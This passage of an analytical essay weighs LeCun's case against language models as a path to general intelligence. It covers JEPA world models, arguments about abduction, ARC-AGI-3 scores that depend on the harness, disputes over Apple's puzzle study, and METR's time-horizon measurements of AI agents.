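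"Agentic systems cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions, and LLMs cannot do this," he said in Delhi, according to Hindustan Times. Coding agents seem to contradict this claim if it is taken literally, since they exist and do useful work. But a coding agent can often work without much foresight, because it can run a program, read the error message and undo the change. A person crossing a road can't make a trial attempt and then undo it. So the argument is strongest for actions that are expensive or irreversible.

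### The comparison with a four-year-old

LeCun often supports his case with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second. So the totals are

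$$20\text{–}30 \times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60\text{–}90 \text{ terabytes}$$

for the model, and

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \text{ megabytes} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

for the child. LeCun rounds both to 100 and concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training only on text.

The arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes people take in doesn't measure how much they learn. At this rate, a child who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text. The accounts clerk, reading eight hours a day, would need 60 years to read that much. Yet the child learns very little from the ceiling, much less than a student can learn from Newton's laws of motion, which fit into a few hundred bytes.

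The two totals are also about the same size, so the amount of data can't explain why a language model can pass a law exam and a four-year-old can carry a cup across a room. LeCun's argument therefore depends on his claim about the kind of data, that text captures only a narrow and abstract part of what people know. The calculation doesn't support that claim.

People who are blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data in the calculation, yet they become lawyers, programmers and parents. This shows that general intelligence doesn't require that data. It isn't evidence that text alone would be enough, because blind people still hear, touch things and move around.

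Many current models also train on images, and some on video. LeCun told the Delhi audience that the child takes in about as much visual data in four years as people upload to YouTube in 30 minutes, so developers of language models have plenty of video to use. His case therefore depends on his other argument, that predicting tokens or pixels is a bad way to learn from video.

### Why predicting pixels is hard

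Suppose a ball is balanced on a ridge and could roll either way. A language model can easily represent both outcomes because it has a list of every possible next token and can give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so there are too many possible next images to list. A network trained to minimise the squared difference between its predicted image and the real one does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, which shows a faint ball on each side of the ridge, even though the real ball only rolls to one side.

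LeCun's example, in 鉅亨網, is an open bottle full of water. If you push it, you know it may fall over, but you can't predict in which direction, let alone how the light will move across the glass. People seem to predict the part that matters and ignore the rest. Video generators instead invent plausible details, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, which quotes him: "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world".

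That claim is too strong. A generator that picks one outcome at random doesn't produce the faint double image, and invented details may do no harm if the planner ignores them. *LeWorldModel*, a March 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote, acknowledges that generative models have simulated games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike, and that agents have learned more efficiently by practising in them. Games are much simpler than kitchens, but they still take generative models beyond text. LeCun's better argument is about computation. A planner may need to compare thousands of possible futures, and drawing every pixel of each one wastes most of the computation.

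### How a JEPA makes a plan

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small one with 15 million parameters, which trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It has two parts. An encoder turns each image $o_t$ into a vector $z_t$ of 192 numbers, and a predictor takes that vector and an action $a_t$ and estimates the vector for the next image:

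$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

The network predicts a vector representing the next image rather than generating the image itself. Training reduces the squared distance between this vector and the one the encoder produces from the actual next image, which favors encodings that leave out unpredictable details.

A JEPA can also make perfect predictions by turning every image into the same vector, which makes the vectors useless. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier JEPAs needed various tricks to prevent it. Maes and colleagues add one term to the loss, which penalises the network unless its vectors follow a bell curve in every direction. Their method has one adjustable setting, compared with six in a rival system.

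To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as $z_g$. It then imagines a sequence of actions, runs the predictor forward to the end of the sequence, and computes the cost

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted final vector. With only two numbers per vector and a goal at (4, 1), a push that should end at (3, 1) costs 1 and a push that should end at (1, 3) costs 13, so the first is better. The real system tries 300 random sequences, keeps the best 30, generates 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this up to 30 times. It can therefore consider 9,000 plans before it moves, and it takes less than a second. That is up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier system that describes each image in far more detail.

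This is the search over predicted consequences that LeCun says language models lack. Maes and colleagues tested it against DINO-WM and another JEPA, PLDM, on four simulated tasks.

| Task | What the system has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Push a T-shaped block into a target position on a flat surface | Better than both rivals |
| Reacher | Move a two-jointed arm into a target position | Better than both rivals |
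| OGBench-Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and put it down in the right place | Slightly worse than DINO-WM |
| Two-Room | Move a dot through a door to a point in the next room | Worse than both rivals |

On Push-T the success rate was 18 percent higher than PLDM's, and 鉅亨網 reports the rate as 96 percent. The term that prevents collapse may have caused the poor result on Two-Room, the simplest task, because a dot in two rooms doesn't vary enough to fill 192 dimensions.

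The system seems to have learned some physics. When an object in a video suddenly jumped to another place, its prediction error rose sharply, but a sudden change of colour made no significant difference. The researchers could also read the position of the block from the vectors, though they had trouble reading the orientation of the cube. In Two-Room, the vectors recorded the dot's position as well as PLDM's did, but the system planned worse than PLDM. Having the information in the network didn't guarantee that the network used it well, as with rhymes in some language models.

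### How far this is from general intelligence

Maes and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, on 10,000 or 20,000 recorded runs in the same environment. The system plans 25 timesteps ahead. In three of the tasks, the goal is an image from 25 timesteps after the starting point in the same recording, so it is certain to be reachable. None of these tests requires the system to choose its own goal, and a goal such as running an accounts department well can't be given as a picture for the planner to compare with its predictions.

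The paper also reports that this JEPA has some of the weaknesses LeCun criticises in language models. Its predictor is a transformer that works from its own earlier predictions, so errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. To deal with this, its developers have it carry out a short plan, check the result and plan again, which an agent built on a language model can also do. The JEPA's weights don't change during planning, so, like a frozen language model, it doesn't learn while in use.

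None of this shows that JEPAs are a bad idea. The limitations the researchers list include short planning horizons, which they suggest addressing by planning at several levels of detail, and the need for suitable recordings. But a method's success at pushing a block across a simulated table is very weak evidence that it will produce human-level intelligence, and no evidence that language models won't.

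LeCun also expects systems of this kind to be safer. According to 鉅亨網, he considers language models "inherently unsafe" and wants a system that simulates each plan before acting and rejects any that breaks a rule. He accepts that its designers might get the rules wrong or that its predictions might be inaccurate. Inaccurate predictions could be a serious problem, because a planner can't enforce the rule "keep the cup upright" if its world model barely represents the cup's orientation, as this one barely represents the cube's.

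### Robots

Robots should be a good test because they have to act in the continuous, noisy world that LeCun has in mind. "We still don't have a robot that can do what a cat can do," he said in Delhi. That is true, but it applies to JEPA robots too.

LeCun's main target is vision-language-action models. Besides the brittleness that VLATest found, 鉅亨網 cites studies in which such models largely ignored their instructions and relied on what they saw. If a robot picks up the cup whether you ask for the cup or the plate, the language model isn't contributing much. His complaint about the cost of demonstrations also depends on a contrast with text, because what a model learns from text carries over to thousands of uses.

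Other results suggest that some of that knowledge carries over to robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind described RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and on recordings of robots, which outputs movements as tokens. It succeeded in 62 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor RT-1, which wasn't trained on web data. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot using its π0.5 model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. The robot made mistakes, and both companies were reporting on their own models. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's verdict that the approach has basically failed.

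The best robot evidence for JEPA is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was still there. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the arms' actions. It could then pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. This supports LeCun's view that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. But moving an object across a table is a much smaller job than tidying a kitchen, so we can't tell from the two sides' results which method is better. To find out, someone would have to give both kinds of system the same robot, recordings and new tasks.

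### A continuous path from one to the other

Dubois (2026, *From Tokens to States*) argues that a language model is already a world model of a very restricted kind, whereas LeCun treats the two as competing approaches. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for what each action does to each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the only kind of action is to add a token, and the result is the longer text. If the state is "The glass fell and" and the action is "broke", the new state is "The glass fell and broke".

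This is correct but proves very little. The rule describes what happens to the text and contains nothing about glass. As Dubois acknowledges, everything the model has learned is in how it chooses the token. By the same definition, the table of word pairs is also a world model, and nobody expects it to become an AGI. Dubois's better argument is that researchers have found representations inside networks, such as those of the Othello board and of places and dates in Meta's Llama 2. On this evidence, LeCun's complaint that language models predict "tokens, not states" is about their output and may not be true of their internal activity.

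Dubois also describes a series of steps from language models to world models. The first is to predict several tokens at once, which improved one set of models by 15 percent on a programming test and which the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted for its V3 model. The second is to predict a summary of the text ahead, such as which words it will contain. The third is to predict the model's own next internal state, as a design called NextLat does. The last is JEPA, which predicts the state of the world after an action. Dubois thinks each step is a natural starting point for the next. If that is right, developers could reach the kind of model LeCun wants by building on language models, and the claim that language models are a dead end would be false.

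However, the path has a gap. Every step before the last can use ordinary internet text, about $10^{13}$ tokens. The last step needs recordings of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. Dubois estimates the supply at about $10^9$ samples, or one for every 10,000 tokens. The best architecture for this step is also unknown. The essay calls this the "true break" but concludes that the path is "not a discontinuous jump". That conclusion is hard to accept when the break comes at the step that adds the consequences of actions, as LeCun would say he has argued all along.

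V-JEPA 2 suggests that the shortage may be less severe than Dubois fears, since the model learned a lot from 62 hours of recorded actions after training on a million hours of video. But it didn't start from a language model. Dubois reports no experiments, so whether training on text is a useful start for this last step remains open, though RT-2 is some evidence that it is.

### Einstein in the lift

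LeCun's usual examples are cats, toddlers and car washes. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument about exceptional human ability. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, and induction finds a rule that fits many observations. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising, as when a clerk sees that a client has paid the same invoice twice and guesses that two people approved it. He thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the creative leap that abduction sometimes requires.

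General relativity is his example because there was so little data to learn it from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Anything she drops hits the floor as it would on a planet, so she can't tell from inside the box whether she is on one. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent.

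Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this idea by simulating bodily experience, and that a system that has only read about falling can't do the same. He grants that a language model could plausibly have derived the rest of the theory, including Mercury's orbit, if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions. It might also have caught the mistake that led Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed them by two years.

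"Structurally incapable" is a great deal to infer from one man's account of one discovery. The essential clue was also available in writing. In Newton's theory, an object's acceleration $a$ under gravity satisfies

$$m_i\,a = m_g\,g,$$

where $m_i$ measures how hard the object is to accelerate and $m_g$ how strongly gravity pulls it. The two always turn out to be equal, and the theory doesn't explain why. A reader who had never fallen off anything could notice the coincidence and ask whether the two were the same thing. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) raises a similar possibility, that Einstein's insight depended less on having a body than on a relation between representations, which the thought experiment revealed.

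*Abduction Without a Body* (2026) disputes the claim that abduction in science always needs continuous contact with the physical world. It points out that one documented exception would refute that claim, and accepts that it could prove little more. Exceptions are hard to document because, as *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* notes, the training data already contains the results of science, so a model that proposes a good hypothesis may not have performed any abduction. Hassabis's test, with its 1911 cut-off, would avoid this problem. There may also be no single ability to test. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes a reply by Gangloff, who thinks the "jump" consists of several abilities that benchmarks should measure separately.

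Zahavy and LeCun recommend different things, although IT之家 presents Zahavy's paper as an echo of LeCun. Zahavy's most promising example of a world model is Genie, which generates environments that an agent can act in, whereas LeCun wants to abandon generative models of the physical world. Zahavy hopes that later versions will work with an abstract representation of physics as well as pixels, which would bring his position closer to LeCun's. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, because mathematicians may be able to explore formal systems without simulating anything physical. He proposes adding world models to AI, which doesn't require removing the language model. If his argument works, it supports the sufficiency claim.

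### LeCun's deadline

LeCun predicted in an interview on 15 May 2026 that everyone will see the need for a new paradigm by early 2027 (Unsupervised Learning podcast, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, 2026). The prediction is unusually specific, but it is about opinion. Researchers could lose confidence in language models because investors had a bad year, or remain confident for a decade and be wrong. Hassabis could also agree that systems need a new kind of memory and call that a new paradigm, while still expecting a language model to be at the core.

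A month later LeCun sounded less categorical. At the VivaTech conference in June he said his own company's approach was "not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The article also reports that he said building better language models could be one path, but "it's kind of a slow way". If that is his considered view, he does not think language models are a dead end, and his disagreement with Hassabis is partly about speed.

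## Results from language models alone and from systems built around them

Whether better language models can lead to general intelligence, even slowly, depends partly on what the newest ones can do. But nearly every published result comes from a model inside some kind of scaffold, so it is hard to know how much of the result is due to the network. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzle tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on the same test, ARC-AGI-3.

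### One model in two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based puzzles on a two-dimensional grid and come without instructions. In one game, the player has to rotate a container and pour paint to reproduce a target picture.

The score for each level compares the number of actions the system takes with the number a person needed, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The formula squares the ratio, so a system that tries everything earns almost nothing:

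$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

Here $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the system's number of actions. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. A system that solved every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would get a total of about 62.7 percent, so that total doesn't mean that a system solved 62.7 percent of the games.

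The baseline at launch was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, so a score of 100 percent is well above what an ordinary person would achieve.

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize also published the scores for each setting.

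| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them from move to move, but it doesn't keep the model's private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

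OpenAI had already shown how much this could matter with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

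Astra's bottom row is harder to explain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. If the model really wrote no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to keep, so the improvement must have come from keeping more of the conversation itself.

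Both harnesses used the same network weights, and the adapter contained no knowledge of the games. It mostly gave the model better access to its own earlier work, as a register gives an ALU access to an earlier result. This is good evidence that a weakness in one system built on a model needn't appear in another system built on the same model. The Standard harness is also a scaffold, since a single forward pass couldn't finish even one game, so the results don't compare a model alone with a model that has help.

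According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet told OpenAI that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format is not. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but it still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

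#### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quoted in its launch announcement, said Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. In the adapter, Astra used on average about half as many actions per level as the median successful player. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but the result still surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

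ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 samples only a small part of that range. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result, and each has a fixed, reachable goal. When a client changes her mind, by contrast, the same work can get a different response and the goal itself can change. The games also don't test whether a system remembers what it learned a month earlier.

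Other companies' models soon showed a similar gap. In *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's December results, Faisal (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter and 70.3 percent without one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the Standard harness, 81.2 percent, although ARC Prize's *Results* puts it slightly below GPT-6.2 in a table that doesn't name the harnesses. The ranking of the models therefore also seems to depend on the software around them.

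### Changing the model and keeping the harness

The Standard harness also allows the opposite comparison, between different models in the same scaffold, which tests whether performance depends mainly on the model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26 percent in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent later that month. Astra then scored 62.7 percent, and Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent after that. The harness supplied no strategy for any of the games, so most of the improvement probably came from the models.

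ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often noticed what a single action did but couldn't combine such observations into an understanding of the game. They also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, an old arcade game with a paddle and bricks, and wasted moves as a result.

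Astra, by contrast, invented a shorthand for its notes on positions, rules and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When another harness let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Nobody had written a method for the game for it, whereas a person had to write the multiplication program for the ALU.

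This counts against LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions, at least in a small world with exact rules. He could fairly reply that a grid of coloured squares is as discrete as text.

#### Where the scaffold does the hard part

Some scaffolds contain most of the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game. The high score reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness much more than the model's ability.

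Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, took a more general approach. Their harness gives a model a place to run code and keeps its histories, memories and skills, but lets the model choose its strategy. They report that it raised a score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 95.5 percent. They argue that such a harness stops failures of the software from looking like failures of the model. This seems right if the same harness helps with unrelated tasks, and they report that it matched or beat other harnesses on long coding jobs and several other kinds of programming. These are the developers' own results, and none of the tasks closely resembles looking after a client.

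#### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores private, which makes it hard to memorise their solutions, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar games. Opus 5 was the first big success on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that the company hasn't explained the improvement.

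The same article describes Guanghan Ning's private test using puzzle games, in which Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

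Since Chollet's definition of intelligence takes practice into account, training of this kind makes a score much harder to interpret. Astra needed fewer actions than people within each game, but OpenAI has not said how many games Astra played in training. People also bring experience of puzzles and video games to the test. Nobody has yet made a fair comparison, which would count both Astra's training and people's earlier experience.

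### Whether models absorb their scaffolds

ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, consists of static puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025. By the end of that year, engineers had achieved far higher scores by putting a model in a refinement loop, in which it proposes a solution, gets feedback on whether the solution fits the examples, and tries again.

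The company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 31 to 54 percent this way, at roughly 40 times the cost per puzzle. That December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached about 54 percent without Poetiq's loop. Johan Land, an independent developer, then built a more elaborate system on GPT-5.2 that scored 72.9 percent. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 77 percent, for about a dollar a puzzle, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July.

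Twice, a scaffold reached a level first and an unassisted model passed it within months. The models may have learned to do what the scaffolds did. A model that writes a long chain of thought can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another without outside software. Chain of thought similarly began as an instruction that users put in their prompts, and developers later trained models to do it. ARC Prize expects other good ideas from harnesses to end up in models too.

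The dates alone can't establish this, because the models may have improved for another reason. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newer test, warns that developers can overfit even a carefully designed set of static puzzles once they produce training data aimed at it. Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently seen many of these puzzles. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the benchmark's usual colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colours.

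Training a model for one test can raise its score a lot without giving it general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC puzzles for about four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76 percent of the public puzzles in the oldest version of the test, but about 17 percent in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a program with no neural network. That is more than four times o3's score, but o3 was tested on a different set of puzzles and could also do other kinds of work, such as writing a contract.

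GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a high score on one benchmark that didn't carry over to another. In the same month, it scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The two scales differ, and the harness partly explains the low ARC-AGI-3 score, but with better memory Sol still reached only 38.3 percent on the public games. Solving static puzzles evidently depended less on the ability to explore something new than Chollet had hoped.

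Some parts of a scaffold may also be easier to train into a model than others. Training can teach a network a strategy, such as checking a guess against the examples, but it can't give the stateless function $f_\theta$ a place to store what happened ten moves ago. A better model can only make better use of the storage it has, for instance by writing denser notes. This would explain why GPT-6.2 still lost 30 points without its adapter, after ARC-AGI-2 had stopped being difficult for the best models. Matt's claim that scaling never produces a program counter fits these results fairly well, if we add that the storage can be very simple.

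### Apple's puzzles and the supposed collapse

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took to show a hard limit on reasoning. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that prompted Brooker's essay, in which the player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Another was a river crossing with pairs of actors and agents, in which no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

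"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, with versions that answer directly. One of the reasoning models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" switched on. The direct versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond some level of difficulty, both kinds failed completely. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

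Gary Marcus called the paper a possible knockout blow for language models. He noted that Claude solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80 percent of the time and almost never with eight, while programmers had solved it by machine in the 1950s. He admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but said we should expect a machine to be more reliable. He concluded that language models are no direct route to AGI.

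#### Output limits

Several critics replied that the models had run out of room to write their answers. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and writing each move takes about ten tokens. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. The failures on the largest puzzles therefore don't show that the models failed to reason.

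But eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, which leaves plenty of space. Compounding errors don't explain the drop either. If Claude had an 80 percent chance of getting all 127 moves right for seven discs, the same error rate per move would give it about a 64 percent chance of getting all 255 right for eight, so something else must have changed.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that listed Claude as his co-author, Alex Lawsen cited answers in which a model described the pattern and then said it would stop there to save space. He also reported that models could solve 15 discs if he asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but both points deserve an answer. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, which appears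 in many textbooks, but it doesn't show that the model can follow the method for 255 steps, which is what Apple was testing.

#### Puzzles without a solution

The reply's strongest point was that Apple's river-crossing test included impossible cases. Six or more pairs can't cross with a boat that holds three people, yet Apple marked the models wrong for not solving these cases. The error was real but limited, because the models had already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 trips.

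*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two most disputed experiments. When the river crossings were limited to those that have a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. But large crossings can be easy. If the boat holds four, one pair can row another pair over, come back, and repeat this until everyone is across. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a few moves at a time so that output length would not be a problem, and models still struggled at around eight discs. Apple was therefore right about a weakness on this puzzle, at least in the models of 2025.

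#### What happened to the limit

The voting system that completed more than a million steps without a mistake was solving this same puzzle with 20 discs. Its designers supplied the method and split the task into single moves, so the result doesn't show that a model would have done either on its own.

Single models have also improved. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps in Sinha and colleagues' addition test, which would be enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 11 discs if each move were as easy as one of those additions. The collapse that Apple measured was real, but it occurred at different points for different models and disappeared when a suitable system was used, so it is weak support for the claim that language models are a dead end. Later successes on a famous puzzle with a known method are equally weak support for the view that language models can reason about anything.

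### Work that takes hours or days

Puzzles last minutes, whereas most paid work takes much longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures this with what it calls a time horizon. It collects tasks, mostly in software, records how long skilled people take over each one, and fits a curve to the agent's successes. The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}},$$

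where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls with length, and $H$ is the horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, and the agent itself may finish much sooner.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in Apple's study, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In March 2026, METR corrected some recent values downward by as much as 20 percent, a small change compared with the overall rise.

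If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 29 percent of 40-hour tasks. It would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take about ten minutes. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for two days. A firm may need 99 percent reliability unless it can check the results cheaply, in which case 80 percent may be enough.

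METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the suite has too few tasks that long. The newest models exceed that limit, so we can't tell from these measurements whether progress has continued at the same rate. The tasks usually come with everything the agent needs and a clear test of success. The suite mostly leaves out work like finding out what people want, which takes up much of the accounts clerk's first week. Since METR tests agents, meaning models with tools and a scaffold, a rising horizon is evidence about the whole system.

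#### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues studied work with no clear test of success. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

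The agents evidently struggled with something other than writing code or running experiments. But two papers are a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. The judges also had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harder to please. The study used models from before Astra, so it would be worth repeating.

In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's team made a similar distinction in December, saying that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. ARC Prize plans to focus its next test, ARC-AGI-4, on tasks that require a new idea.

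OpenAI's account of its own laboratory suggests that people still do much of the formalising. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. The company made these measurements itself, and a count of interventions doesn't distinguish answering a quick question about a file from noticing that the agent has spent hours testing the wrong hypothesis.
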